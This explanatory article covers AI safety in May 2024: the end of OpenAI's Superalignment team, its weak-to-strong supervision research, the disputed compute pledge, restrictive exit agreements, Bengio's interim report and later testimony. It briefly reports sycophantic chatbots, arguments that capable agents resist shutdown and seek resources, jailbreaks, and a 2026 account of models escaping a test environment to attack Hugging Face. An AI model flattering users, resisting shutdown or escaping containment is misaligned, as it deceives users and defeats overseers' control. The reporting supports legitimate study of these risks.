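# AI safety in May 2024: the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, the exit agreements and the Seoul summit

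## What was the state of AI and AI safety in May 2024?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because people lose control of the systems they have built. By the spring of 2024 it had grown from a specialist worry into a subject for heads of government, largely because of ChatGPT, the chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released in November 2022. In May 2024 several of its disputes came to a head within about two weeks:

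- 13 May: OpenAI launches GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images.
- 14 May: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, announce that they are leaving.
- 14 May: Chinese and American envoys meet in Geneva to discuss AI.
- 17 May: News breaks that OpenAI has disbanded the Superalignment team.
- 17 May: The news site Vox reveals the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements.
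- 17 May: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework.
- 17 May: The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI appears.
- 20 May: The actress Scarlett Johansson objects in public to ChatGPT's "Sky" voice.
- 21 May: The two-day Seoul summit opens, and sixteen companies sign safety commitments.
- 28 May: OpenAI's board sets up a Safety and Security Committee.

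### Alignment and frontier AI

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is hard because developers don't write a modern language model line by line. They train it on a vast amount of text and then have to find out how it behaves. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim report of 17 May by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, described two ways alignment can fail. Developers may reward the wrong thing. For instance, they train chatbots to produce answers that human raters like, and several widely used chatbots had learned to agree with their users regardless of the truth. Or developers may reward the right thing in a setting too unlike the real world, so the good behaviour doesn't carry over. Some researchers had found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were scarce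 in their training data.

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. In May 2024 the term covered OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra, which newer models have long since overtaken. These models could hold a conversation, write short computer programs and solve textbook science problems. GPT-2, the best language model of 2019, could not always count to ten. Bengio reported that most experts agreed the models of 2024 could not reliably avoid false statements, do household chores through a robot, or develop entirely new complex ideas.

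### November 2023: a firing and a summit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it later set up a commercial arm to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept legal control. The directors had a duty to put the mission of building AI that benefits humanity ahead of investors' interests. On 17 November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, voted for the firing.

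Altman's removal lasted five days. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, recounted in Fortune that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quickly negotiated Altman's return amid fears that the company would split, and that Sutskever apologised within days for his part. Most of the directors who had voted against Altman lost their seats. Reuters reported at the time that the firing might have been related to a secret project on higher reasoning, and "What did Ilya see?" became a catchphrase online. However, the board's stated reason concerned candour, and it named no technical discovery. The episode showed that the directors had the legal right to remove the chief executive but could not sustain that decision against the staff and the main investor together.

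Two weeks before the firing, on 1 and 2 November, the British government had hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration calling for cooperation on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States each announced a state-backed AI safety institute to test advanced models and study their risks. The governments present also agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, loosely modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Britain and South Korea co-hosted a second summit in Seoul six months later.

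### GPT-4o and the "Sky" voice

Before May 2024, ChatGPT's voice mode used three models in sequence. One transcribed the user's speech, a GPT model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. The transcription lost tone of voice, laughter and background noise, and according to OpenAI, users waited an average of 2.8 seconds for a reply with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni") replaced the three models with a single neural network that OpenAI had trained on text, images and sound together. It answered speech in about a third of a second on average, close to human response time in conversation. On written English it performed roughly as well as GPT-4 Turbo, so the advance was in speed, voice and price, and OpenAI made the model available to free users. OpenAI demonstrated the new voice features on 13 May but did not release them to the first paying users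 until the end of July.

That July the Washington Post reported, citing mainly unnamed employees, that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders, and had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were complete. A spokeswoman said the company had cut no corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the testing team told the paper that one week had been enough, though the timing was tight. OpenAI's assessment, published in August, rated GPT-4o "medium" risk, a level at which its rules allowed release. The episode is therefore better evidence of the company's priorities than of any danger from the model.

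A bigger dispute concerned Sky, one of five voices that ChatGPT had offered since September 2023. In the launch demonstrations, many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who plays an AI assistant in Spike Jonze's film *Her*. Hetzner noted the comparison to the film that week, and Altman had posted the word "her" on launch day. OpenAI withdrew Sky on the weekend of 19 May. On 20 May Johansson stated that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice the system, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the launch. OpenAI denied any imitation. It said that another professional actress had recorded Sky in her natural voice, and that it had cast this actress before it approached Johansson. The Washington Post then examined recordings and documents and spoke to the other actress's agent, and its findings supported OpenAI's account of the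 casting. Nobody has shown that the company copied Johansson's voice. Her account of the approaches has not been refuted either, and together with Altman's post it explains why so few people were inclined to believe the denial.

### What the experts put on record

The British government published the interim report on 17 May, according to the trade body techUK's *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*. The UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024) presented it as material for the following week's talks in Seoul. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, chaired the work. He explained on his website, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), that the mandate was to synthesise the scientific evidence and show where researchers disagree, without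 recommending policy.

Seventy-five experts contributed to Bengio's report. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated a member of an advisory panel, and sixteen people led by Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, wrote the text. The senior advisers ranged from Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who has warned for years about losing control of AI, to Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims for the technology. Bengio took no input from private-sector representatives, to avoid conflicts of interest (although Japan's nominee to the panel worked for Sony), so the people who knew the newest models best had no say. Only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, put a dissent on record. He found the tone "excessively negative" and regretted that the writers had left out human rights assessments.

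Bengio and his co-authors sorted the risks into three classes. Malicious use covers fraud, fake sexual images, disinformation, hacking and help with weapons. Malfunctions include products that do not work as advertised, biased decisions and, in the extreme case, loss of control. Systemic risks come from wide adoption and include job losses, dependence on a few suppliers, energy use, and harm to privacy and copyright.

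The evidence for these risks was very uneven, as the report acknowledged. Scams and deepfakes were already well documented. The report found no strong evidence that current systems gave an attacker seeking biological weapons more help than an internet search, and no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking. Both findings were out of date by February 2026, when *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described criminal and state-linked groups using AI in their operations. It also reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

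On testing, the interim report makes uncomfortable reading for anyone who hoped to regulate by examination. Testers give a model many inputs and look at what comes out. Bengio and his co-writers called these "spot checks", useful for finding faults but unable to give any quantitative guarantee, because a model may behave differently with other users or in other circumstances. They went through the methods and found a weakness in each:

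- Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, mislead when the answers have leaked into the training data. The comparison with people can be flimsy too: "human performance" on ImageNet, a famous image-recognition test, came from one graduate student.
- Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, had missed many of the jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) that ordinary users went on to discover.
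- Outside audits depend on access. Companies often let auditors put questions to a model without letting them examine its inner workings or its training data.

Looking inside the model might have made up for this, but hardly anyone could do it usefully. "Developers still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate," the experts wrote. A model may consist of trillions of numerical parameters, adjusted automatically in training, and even the people who built it don't know what most of them do. Interpretability, the study of how these parameters work, was a young field. Its techniques often gave conflicting results, and some had produced convincing explanations that turned out to be wrong.

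The writers also described a newer practice in which developers name in advance the capabilities that would require them to add safeguards. They liked the idea of setting thresholds before a model reaches them, but said more work was needed to tell whether following a given set of thresholds would keep risk at an acceptable level. Google DeepMind published a framework of this kind on the same day, and the companies at Seoul promised to write their own.

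### Where they disagreed

Experts disagreed most about how fast AI would progress. "Some experts think a slowdown of progress is by far most likely," Bengio and his co-authors wrote, while others thought that "extremely rapid progress is possible or likely". They did not count how many experts held each view. The two groups interpreted recent progress differently. Each year, developers had roughly quadrupled the compute used for their largest models (the computing power used to train and run AI, mostly specialised chips), and test scores had risen with it. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4 scored 42.5%, and later techniques raised the same model's score to 84.3%.

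One camp saw real gains in understanding here, and expected that much more compute and some moderate new ideas could bring AI to human level on most mental tasks. The other held that systems of this type lack basic parts of intelligence, such as causal reasoning, common sense and the ability to generalise from a few examples, and that size alone would not supply them. If so, progress would depend on conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and can take many years. The experts recorded only that researchers were still debating whether scaling had brought any "progress on fundamental challenges such as causal reasoning". The sceptics could point to some odd failures, such as that a model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" could not automatically say who the ninth Chancellor was.

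The report made one projection with a date. If trends held, some models at the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times as much training compute as the largest published in 2023, with training methods 3 to 20 times as efficient. Together, these increases would multiply effective compute by 120 to 2,000. Shortages of data, chips, money or electricity could each hinder this growth.

As of late 2026, the evidence clearly goes against the people who expected AI progress to slow. A full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025 and involved 96 experts, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). A year later Bengio and colleagues judged that events had "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" it had outlined. They still found little agreement on what comes next, and offered four scenarios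 for 2030, from a complete stall to AI that equals a human remote worker. Test scores had kept rising. The best systems scored under 2% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, at its release in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5 later reached about 25%. Bengio and colleagues still doubted how well test results carry over to real work. They reported a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, although the programmers believed that the tools were making them more productive. Whether AI will speed up AI research is also an open question. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, specialists gave a 20% chance that six years' progress would soon be compressed into two, and skilled general forecasters gave an 8% chance.

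Experts in 2024 also disagreed about loss of control, but on this question they had almost no data to argue about. The term meant a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even once they are clearly doing harm. Experts broadly agreed that no existing system was capable of this. Bengio and his co-authors reported that some experts thought such scenarios implausible for future systems, others thought them likely, and a third group saw them as "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity".

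The case for concern rested partly on mathematical proofs about idealised agents. They show that an agent that plans well enough will often resist being switched off and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. The objection is that most of these proofs assume a goal picked at random, whereas developers have a good deal of influence over what their systems pursue. Experiments at the time gave only weak support for the concern. Experts had no agreed method for estimating how likely the danger was, so they could not settle the question, and they warned that opinion was no substitute for research.

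Developers aligned the models of the time by having people judge their output, which works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. The report said it was unclear whether people could supervise a system more capable than themselves, and called the published research "highly preliminary". The leading companies did most of that research. At OpenAI it was the job of the Superalignment team, whose two leaders had announced their departure three days before the report came out.

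## Why did OpenAI's Superalignment team end?

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The company broke the team up ten months later, after both its leaders left in the same week of May 2024. The people involved disagree about why the team ended, and much of the argument concerns OpenAI's loosely worded promise of computing power.

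### The plan of July 2023

Sutskever and Leike set out the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and that they had no way of controlling it. They expected the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to fail because people could not reliably judge the answers of a system much smarter than themselves.

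The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute to align its more capable successors. The plan depended on being able to trust the first such system. The team would use AI models to help people grade work that was too hard for them to grade alone, and it would automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

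Critics thought the plan was circular. An AI that does alignment research as well as a person can probably do most other AI research too, so the first step already produces the kind of system that the plan is supposed to make safe. Any flaw in that system might pass to its successors. Leike replied in a podcast interview that people didn't have to align a vastly superior intelligence in one go, only the next generation of models, which he considered a much easier problem. Researchers can test whether small steps stop errors from accumulating, and the team's main experiment was a start.

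### Can a weak model supervise a strong one?

No superhuman AI existed to experiment on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a stand-in: a small language model took the place of the human supervisor, and a much larger one, up to GPT-4, took the place of the superintelligence. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers to some task, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
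2. Train the large model on those flawed labels and test it.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do at best (its "ceiling").

They then calculated the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (large model's score with weak labels − small model's score) ÷ (ceiling score − small model's score)

In an invented example, the small model gets 60% of the questions right, the large model's ceiling is 90%, and the large model trained on the small one's labels gets 75%. Training on those labels closes 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it reached its ceiling despite the errors in the labels.

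In nearly every test, the large model outperformed its teacher. Burns and colleagues think this is because earlier training has already given the large model a lot of knowledge about the task, so the labels only have to indicate which knowledge to use. Their best result came from 22 standard language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student. Plain training recovered about 25% of the gap, and the figure rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reinforce the large model's confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels.

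They did much worse at predicting which of several chatbot answers a person would prefer, the task closest to real alignment work. There the large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. They also tested the small-steps idea directly, with a chain of models, each used to train a slightly larger one. The chain helped with chess puzzles but made little difference on the language tasks and none on predicting preferences.

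Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice. They also gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder than the version they tested. GPT-4 learned from text written by people, which included examples of human-level performance on these tasks, whereas nobody can supply examples of superhuman performance. A future model will also know human behaviour very well, so it may learn to predict what its supervisor would say instead of giving its own best answer. They concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later analysed some of this mathematically. The main limits come from the quality of the weak teacher and the training objective, and a strong model trained too long on weak labels overfits to them.

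So after five months the team had a usable way of measuring the problem, and some evidence that the standard method would fail.

### The week of 14 May

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May. In his farewell post he said he trusted the company to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) "both safe and beneficial". AGI is AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. Leike followed within hours, posting only that he had resigned.

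Press accounts differ on when Leike resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) put his resignation on Friday 17 May, two days after Sutskever's. According to the summary of CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*, Leike had resigned earlier in the week and gave his reasons on Friday, which fits the sequence better.

Leike gave his reasons for resigning in a thread on X, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point". His team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had launched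 GPT-4o four days before the thread.

That Friday, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. According to Kahn, the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them to other groups.

One later report puts the end of Superalignment in late 2024. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in a lawsuit against the company in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, she said OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team, AGI Readiness, and also disband Superalignment. The date for Superalignment can't be right, because several news organisations had covered that team's end in May 2024. The report probably confuses it with the end of AGI Readiness, which OpenAI did dissolve in late 2024.

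### Did OpenAI keep its compute promise?

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". All of the half-dozen people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune said it never received anything close to that. The team got a much smaller amount from the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

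Kahn's sources were anonymous. They said they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, the shares in the company they had already earned. But Leike had made the same complaint under his own name.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its word. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and the pledge's wording allows very different schedules. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The pledge would then cover 20 units over four years. OpenAI could hand over 5 units a year, or 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last, and either would keep the promise to the letter. The same source said the pledge could also mean 20% in each of the four years.

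The words "to date" also matter, because they fix the amount while the company grows. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, from 100 units to 200, 400 and 800, a steady 5 units would fall from 5% of the total in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

On an even schedule, the team was due only about 4 of its 20 units by May 2024, so the fact that it had not received 20% doesn't prove much. The refusals are more damaging, because OpenAI was turning down requests from a team whose whole budget was far below the promised amount. Work done elsewhere in OpenAI might have counted toward the promise, since the announcement dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, but OpenAI did not make that argument when Fortune asked.

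According to a summary in Tech Brew, a business newsletter, a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 found that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. In the invented example, an even split would give the team 5% of the original total. For that to amount to only 2%, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow two and a half times within ten months. That is possible for a company expanding so fast, but old chips also do less work than new ones. The loosest reading of the pledge might excuse OpenAI, but few people who read "20%" in July 2023 can have expected so little.

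### Competing explanations

Leike's explanation was that safety had lost out to products. This fits Fortune's (2024) report that newcomers often had backgrounds in product, sales and marketing, while earlier employees had come from AI research or the safety community.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that people worried about dangerous AI would leave OpenAI only if the company had stopped supporting their work. With the leading models to study and plenty of money, he reasoned, it was about the best place in the world for them to work. He considered the possibility that the team had become unnecessary and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, but objected that both men could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable. Even if opinion inside OpenAI had honestly changed, he thought it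 was reckless to disband the team ten months after calling the danger existential.

Salib's explanation fits Leike well but Sutskever rather poorly. By Kahn's account, Sutskever had done no work at OpenAI since November, so his exit is weak evidence of how the company treated safety in the spring. He publicly expressed confidence in the company when he left. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, he explained that he had "a big new vision", which became his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Salib also doesn't address the possibility that OpenAI still wanted the research done, but no longer by a separate team.

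Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put more effort into testing the models it was building and less into theoretical methods for future ones. There is a reasonable case for that, since real models can surprise people in ways that theory misses. But the Superalignment team also experimented on real models, and its main experiment ran on GPT-4. Its founding argument was that methods which work on today's models will fail once people can no longer judge the output, a problem that more testing of today's models may not reveal.

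A different defence came from outside the company. Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that several AI safety experts thought it might have been a mistake to separate the team from the rest of research, partly because this can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Researchers who sit beside the people building the models can influence them earlier. The drawback, Holmes wrote, was that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. This is a good argument about where safety researchers should sit, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI refused the team chips.

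Sutskever's loss of influence may explain that better. He had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and after Altman's return he had no part in directing the team. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on it had enough influence to win arguments about compute, and five of them said the shortage got worse after the board crisis. One source disagreed and said the trouble began in the team's first days. The two accounts are compatible if the team was short of compute from the start and then lost the one person who could complain effectively. This explanation also supports Leike's more than it conflicts with it, because a team with a firm claim to a fifth of the company's compute should not have needed an influential advocate to get it.

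There is good evidence that by the spring of 2024 the team was short of compute and had little support from management. The motive is less certain. No public document shows OpenAI's leaders deciding to give up this research in favor of products, and several executives, not just Altman, refused the team's requests.

### What witnesses said under oath

In 2026 some of the people involved had to testify in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. He had sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* said the case came to center on whether either Musk or Altman could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control.

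Sutskever told the court that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). Campbell said that OpenAI shifted its focus from research towards commercial products while she worked there. Under cross-examination, she accepted that the company needed computing power to develop products but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

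Murati testified about the board inside OpenAI that reviews new models before release. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reported that Altman had told Murati the legal department had cleared a model to skip this review. A lawyer asked her whether he had been telling the truth, and she said no. Her testimony is evidence that Altman was not candid about safety rules, but it does not directly concern the Superalignment team. According to Kahn, Murati herself had helped to refuse the team its chips.

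Zico Kolter, however, testified that he had not seen OpenAI put profit ahead of safety. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the company's board in August 2024, after the Superalignment team had ended. He said about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* lists safety training, monitoring of released models and investigations among their tasks. Most of this work protects people from current products, while Superalignment had a different job.

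On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided who was right about safety. Musk said he would appeal.

### What became of the work

On 28 May 2024, Leike joined Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff. He said his new team would continue the superalignment mission and work on topics including weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research.

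On the same day, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board on safety decisions across all its projects. Its members were Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-person board, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. OpenAI corrected this in September 2024, when Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair, with authority to delay a model's release.

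More researchers left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI's governance team in April, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of about 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He did not think they had coordinated: "it's just people sort of individually giving up". His count is a former employee's estimate, but the departures of Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu are on record. With them gone, at least five of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left within nine months of its publication. Some of those who stayed continued similar projects on other teams, so OpenAI did not abandon the research altogether. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

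Two years later OpenAI reorganised its safety staff again. In July 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

A dispute then arose over OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had closed the team at the end of July, weeks after some of the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and added OpenAI's denial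 a day later: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

The two sides largely agree on the facts but dispute whether the current structure still amounts to a team. Separate leaders now handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. Constantin had objected that no single team had an overall view anymore. By OpenAI's description, Jain is now responsible for that view.

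## What did OpenAI's exit agreements require of departing employees?

Leike said why he left OpenAI, but most of the other safety researchers who had quit in the months before him did not. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper (2024) offered an explanation for their silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She had seen OpenAI's exit agreements, which forbade signers from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Departing employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned.

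### How the agreements worked

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as profit participation units, which are claims on a share of the company's future profits. People who work at start-ups generally think of vested equity as money already paid, but OpenAI attached conditions to it. Piper's second report, which Vox published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The conditions worked like this:

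1. Under the founding documents of the company that held the employees' equity, a leaver's vested units would vanish unless he or she signed a "general release" within 60 days.
2. A general release is normally a waiver of legal claims against an employer. OpenAI's version also contained a nondisparagement clause (a ban on criticising the company) with no end date, and a confidentiality clause that covered the agreement itself. Anyone who admitted that the agreement existed was breaking it.
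3. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. When one leaver asked for another week and another for two, OpenAI pushed back. It told the second that not signing "could impact your equity".
4. One man still refused and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his units and told him he wouldn't be able to sell them. Nobody can sell units on a stock exchange, so holders depend on tender offers, occasional sales that OpenAI arranges. The founding documents let the company decide who could take part.

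Signing did not end the risk, because OpenAI could also take the units from someone who later broke the agreement. Most leavers signed.

### Kokotajlo's choice

Kokotajlo quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". Under the terms of the exit papers, he would lose his units unless he agreed never to say that in public or explain why he was silent.

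He refused, though he estimated on the web forum LessWrong that the equity would have made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity's value at nearly $2 million. He still wasn't entirely free to talk, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining continued to protect the company's secrets.

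In her first report, Piper treated the money as lost. Within a week, OpenAI promised that people who had not signed, including Kokotajlo, would also keep their vested units. He could not have known this would happen when he decided not to sign.

### What did Altman know?

On 18 May Altman posted an apology. He said OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, but admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. On 22 May Vox published the names on the documents.

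| Document | What it provided | Who signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding documents of the equity holding company, 10 April 2023 | Vested units vanish without a release within 60 days; the company decides who may sell | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Separation letter | The leaver must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
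| Exit agreement | Lifelong ban on criticism, and secrecy about the agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

The documents show that Altman approved the power to cancel equity, and all three signatures on the signature page are his. But chief executives do sign long legal documents that their lawyers have prepared, and nothing in these shows that he read the clauses or knew staff were using them to pressure people. Gizmodo therefore went a little too far in taking the documents to suggest that he did know. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

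Kwon wrote to employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, which would be around the time Kokotajlo left. But Kwon had signed a letter that stated the condition in plain language. And if managers found the problem in April, they did not tell former employees until after Vox reported it.

A stronger accusation came in April 2025, when twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the exit agreements, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor. No published document establishes whether Altman lied. His account could still be true, but only if he did not know the terms of an important document that he alone had signed.

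### Why an unused threat still worked

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and no one has produced a case where it did. But the threat alone could still have influenced what departing employees did.

Suppose a departing employee has units worth $1 million and thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she criticised it. Speaking up would cost her an expected $100,000 and bring her no money. Many people would keep quiet even if cancellation were much less likely, especially if the units were most of what they owned. She might feel safer if she knew that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's units, but the people who could have told her had signed agreements that forbade them to mention the subject.

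If the threat of losing equity led nearly everyone to sign and stay silent, OpenAI would have had no reason to cancel anyone's equity, so the absence of cancellations is what one would expect from a threat that worked. The lack of public criticism from former staff before May 2024 is also very weak evidence of what they thought of the company.

OpenAI's power to block sales further weakens its defence that it had taken nothing away. Someone who can never sell a unit still owns it, so OpenAI could have made the equity nearly worthless and that defence would still have been true.

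### The reversal

On 22 May OpenAI told Vox that it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed. It then sent former employees a memo, seen by CNBC, saying that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the recipient had signed. OpenAI also said in the memo that it would not enforce the clauses against soliciting its staff.

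OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the leaver. The exception has some logic, because these agreements protect both sides, but the people most likely to have negotiated one were senior and would have known the most. OpenAI did not say how many people the exception covered.

OpenAI also kept control over tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had in the past been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Piper thought OpenAI should promise never to exclude anyone for refusing to sign an exit agreement or for criticising the company.

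### Would a court have enforced the terms?

The exit agreements were quite possibly unenforceable. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI offered departing employees only equity they had already earned in return for their silence. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". California also restricts clauses that stop people from talking about unlawful acts at work, and in 2023 the federal labour board ruled against employers who offered ordinary staff severance agreements with broad restrictions on what they could say.

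OpenAI could have replied that the units were conditional from the start, because the founding documents had always required a release. Departing employees could answer that nobody who accepts units on condition of signing a "general release" expects it to include a lifelong ban on criticism. The employees' argument seems to me the better one as a matter of common sense, though no court has ruled on it.

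The prospect of winning in court was little help to someone with a week to decide. The agreement also sent disputes to arbitration, which is private and sets no public precedent. OpenAI's ability to block sales rested on a separate power, so a departing employee could have defeated the nondisparagement clause and still been unable to sell. The man who sought legal advice learned this when OpenAI changed its threat instead of defending the original one.

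### The former directors speak

On 26 May, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, wrote in The Economist that OpenAI's attempt to govern itself had failed because no company's own rules could reliably withstand pressure to make a profit. They called for government regulation. They also wrote that senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying".

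Toner gave details two days later on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, and Larry Summers, a director and former US Treasury secretary, replied in The Economist on 30 May. They rejected the claims and cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. The review found that the firing was not caused by concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor and Summers said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

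Toner and McCauley had complained mainly about Altman's honesty, which was not the charge the review answers. WilmerHale itself attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers dealt with Toner's examples. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had misinformed her about a safety review. This makes Toner's last example easier to believe, although Murati was describing a different conversation.

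### From exit papers to a "right to warn"

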